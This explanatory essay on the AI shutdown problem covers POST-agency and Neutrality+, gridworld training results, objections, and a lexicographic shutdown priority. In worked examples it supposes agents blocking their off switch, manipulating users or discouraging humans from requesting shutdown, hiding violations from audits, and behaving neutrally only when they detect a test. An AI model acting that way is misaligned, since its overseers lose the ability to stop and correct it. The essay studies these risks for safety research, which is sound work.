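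An agent that is sure of its goal can also value oversight if it expects people to catch errors in how it pursues that goal. This gives it a good reason to leave the off switch alone, but the reason weakens as the agent becomes more competent. The paper's argument also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, an assumption that one of the best-developed proposals for shutdown deliberately drops.

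### An agent that is neutral about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life from start to shutdown. Such an agent may prefer making more paperclips to making fewer over the same length of time, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

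Lacking a preference differs from valuing two things equally. If an ordinary agent values a short trajectory and a long one equally, adding a single paperclip to the long one makes the agent prefer it. A POST agent still has no preference, however many paperclips are added. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefers mint with the chips to mint without. No set of utility numbers can represent that pattern, but people often have such preferences. In practice, Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference if it chooses between the two options at random.

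Together with some other conditions, POST implies a rule that Thornley calls Neutrality+. When two actions leave the same trajectory lengths possible, the agent adds up how well each action would turn out at each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. Suppose it can block its shutdown button at a loss of 1 paperclip:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if it runs on | Probability of early shutdown | Expected paperclips | Sum used by the neutral agent |
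|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 50 | 30% | 38 | 60 |
| Block it | 9 | 49 | 1% | 48.6 | 58 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button, but the neutral agent leaves it alone. The neutral agent's margin of 2 doesn't depend on either probability, so better predictions about shutdown can't reduce it, even if the agent knows both probabilities exactly. The agent also doesn't need good aims, since in this example it cares only about paperclips. But as with Holtman's agent, a side benefit could change the result. If blocking the button gained the agent one extra paperclip at each length, the sum would be 62 and the neutral agent would block the button.

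Thornley argues for this approach because POST is simple. Training an agent never to resist shutdown requires it to learn what counts as resistance, which depends on complicated human preferences. For example, it has to learn that manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance but doing good work to avoid shutdown doesn't. Choosing at random between trajectory lengths is much easier to specify. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case designers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

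### What tests on trained agents found

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, so Thornley and several co-authors devised a different reward. The agent goes through the same small environment many times, and the reward for each run is multiplied by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/n)

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs had the same length, n is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen nine short runs would get 62 per cent of the normal reward for a tenth short run and 161 per cent for a long one. If it could remember its earlier choices, it would alternate between the two lengths. The designers prevent it from remembering, so its best policy is to choose at random. The method therefore needs the agent to be ignorant of its earlier choices during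 training, but the resulting preference doesn't depend on ignorance afterwards.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* and found that simple agents could learn this behaviour in a gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried more capable learning methods and tested the agents in gridworlds they had never seen. The agents collected coins of different values and could press a button that delayed shutdown.

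Cullen and colleagues measured agents' usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness was the share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given how long it ran. Neutrality was how random its choice of length was, with a maximum of 1 for an even split between two lengths. Agents trained with two standard reinforcement learning methods scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. An agent that split 79 to 21 in every gridworld would have a neutrality of about 0.75, so these agents' choices were noticeably random but far from even.

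They were also 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept these agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds. A language model did better, with a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0.96, but its task was much easier. It read a description of a gridworld and picked one of five courses of action, such as pressing the button and collecting the more valuable coin.

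Random choices between coins don't show that a model would refuse to give anything up to run longer. Cullen and colleagues describe their results as early evidence and say experiments in larger, more realistic environments are a priority.

### Objections to neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before it shuts down, or press a button to run longer and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad likens the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they end up in jail.

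Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximised that total would reliably choose to run longer, which is the preference they are trying to remove, so part of the loss in usefulness is unavoidable. How much this matters depends on the job. People usually decide how long an office assistant should run, so its indifference may do little harm, but a robot on a distant planet would be a waste of money if it made no effort to keep itself working.

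Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary, because the arguments that agents will resist shutdown rest on strong assumptions. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, for example, assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad objects that an agent trained not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either, even if its training never covered albino snakes. This is a good reason not to assume that agents will resist shutdown by default. Whether the sacrifice is still worth making depends on how much harm a single agent that did resist could do.

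Another objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences might decide to complete them. Suppose it is on course for a long trajectory with 10 paperclips. It has no preference between that and a short trajectory with 5, so it may switch. It also has no preference between the short trajectory and a long one with 9, so it may switch again. It has then given up a paperclip for nothing and might change its preferences to avoid such losses. Thornley replies that the agent can instead avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice then depends on what it did earlier. But designers only need this behavior to be possible, and they can try to train it.

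Neutrality concerns only shutdown, so a neutral agent with bad aims could still do a great deal of damage before anybody pressed the button. It might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Exact copies of it would be neutral too, and it wouldn't sacrifice anything to keep its projects secret just to run for longer. But if it had some other reason to build a successor, its neutrality wouldn't guarantee that the successor was neutral.

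### Putting shutdown above every task

The December 2025 paper by Benavoli and colleagues argues that safe AI needs three things: uncertainty about what people want, room for incomplete preferences, and non-Archimedean utilities. The incomplete preferences are the human's, not the agent's as in Thornley's proposal. The third requirement concerns shutdown. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains outweigh any large one.

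Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 100 for following an instruction to shut down, and each task it could complete by ignoring the instruction is worth 30. It obeys if it has three tasks left, which are worth 90 together, but not if it has four. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which it disobeys. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 50, so the robot could no longer rank a task worth 50 above one worth 30.

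Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic order, in which the robot first compares its options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties. No amount of useful work can then outweigh the instruction. This is an advantage over a fixed penalty for lasting damage, which a large enough reward can always outweigh.

They advise designers to build this order in and let the robot learn only the value of tasks. If the training data doesn't record whether the human had asked for a shutdown, for example, the robot may learn that people generally prefer it on or off.

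A strict order is hard to combine with risk. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might never drive, since every trip has some chance of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. But the same difficulty could arise if the robot can affect how reliably its switch works. Suppose an hour of checking would reduce the chance of a failure from two in a million to one in a million. The robot would rank that hour above any amount of useful work, and afterwards it could probably find something else to check. This problem doesn't arise in the model because the robot only chooses whether to shut down.

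The order also applies only once the human has decided whether to ask the robot to stop. A robot that obeys her does equally well on the first comparison whether or not she asks, so its preference between the two depends on its tasks. It can usually complete more of them if she never asks, which gives it a reason to discourage her from asking. A neutral agent would not give up anything to discourage her just to run for longer.

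The three requirements also serve different purposes. The priority for shutdown, which is the paper's solution to the shutdown problem, works even if the robot is certain of everything. Uncertainty matters only for the tasks, where it can give the robot a reason to consult a human who makes mistakes.

### What has to take the place of uncertainty

Each of these schemes replaces the agent's ignorance with something that designers have to supply and protect.

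| Scheme | What it needs | How a more capable agent could defeat it | What the agent would do if it could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | An unpredictable draw, violations that leave evidence, and a penalty the agent can't escape | By hiding violations or escaping the penalty | Remove it |
| Neutrality about length | Training that produces the preference, and an agent that sticks to its plans | By finding side benefits in blocking shutdown | Keep it unless removal has some other benefit |
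| Priority for shutdown | A rule that the agent applies correctly, and clear instructions | By preventing the instruction | Keep it |

The last column matters for agents that can modify themselves. An agent normally judges a change to itself by its current preferences. In the paperclip example, if the neutral agent turned itself into an ordinary maximiser, the new version would block the button and reduce the sum from 60 to 58, so the agent has a reason not to make the change. A robot that puts shutdown first has an even stronger reason to keep that priority, because without it the robot might disobey an instruction later. But it could have the same reason to stop its designers from changing the priority, even if they had found a mistake in it. Thornley's proposal covers only shutdown, not other parts of corrigibility such as accepting modification.

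Audits work on any agent that cares about the penalty, whatever its other aims, so they need no special training. The other two schemes work only if the agent really has the intended preference, and designers mostly have to judge that from its behaviour. A model that recognised a test of neutrality could choose at random during the test and still try to avoid shutdown in real use. Until designers can read preferences directly from a model's internal workings, their confidence in a scheme that needs no uncertainty will depend partly on tests that work only if the model is unsure whether it is being tested.
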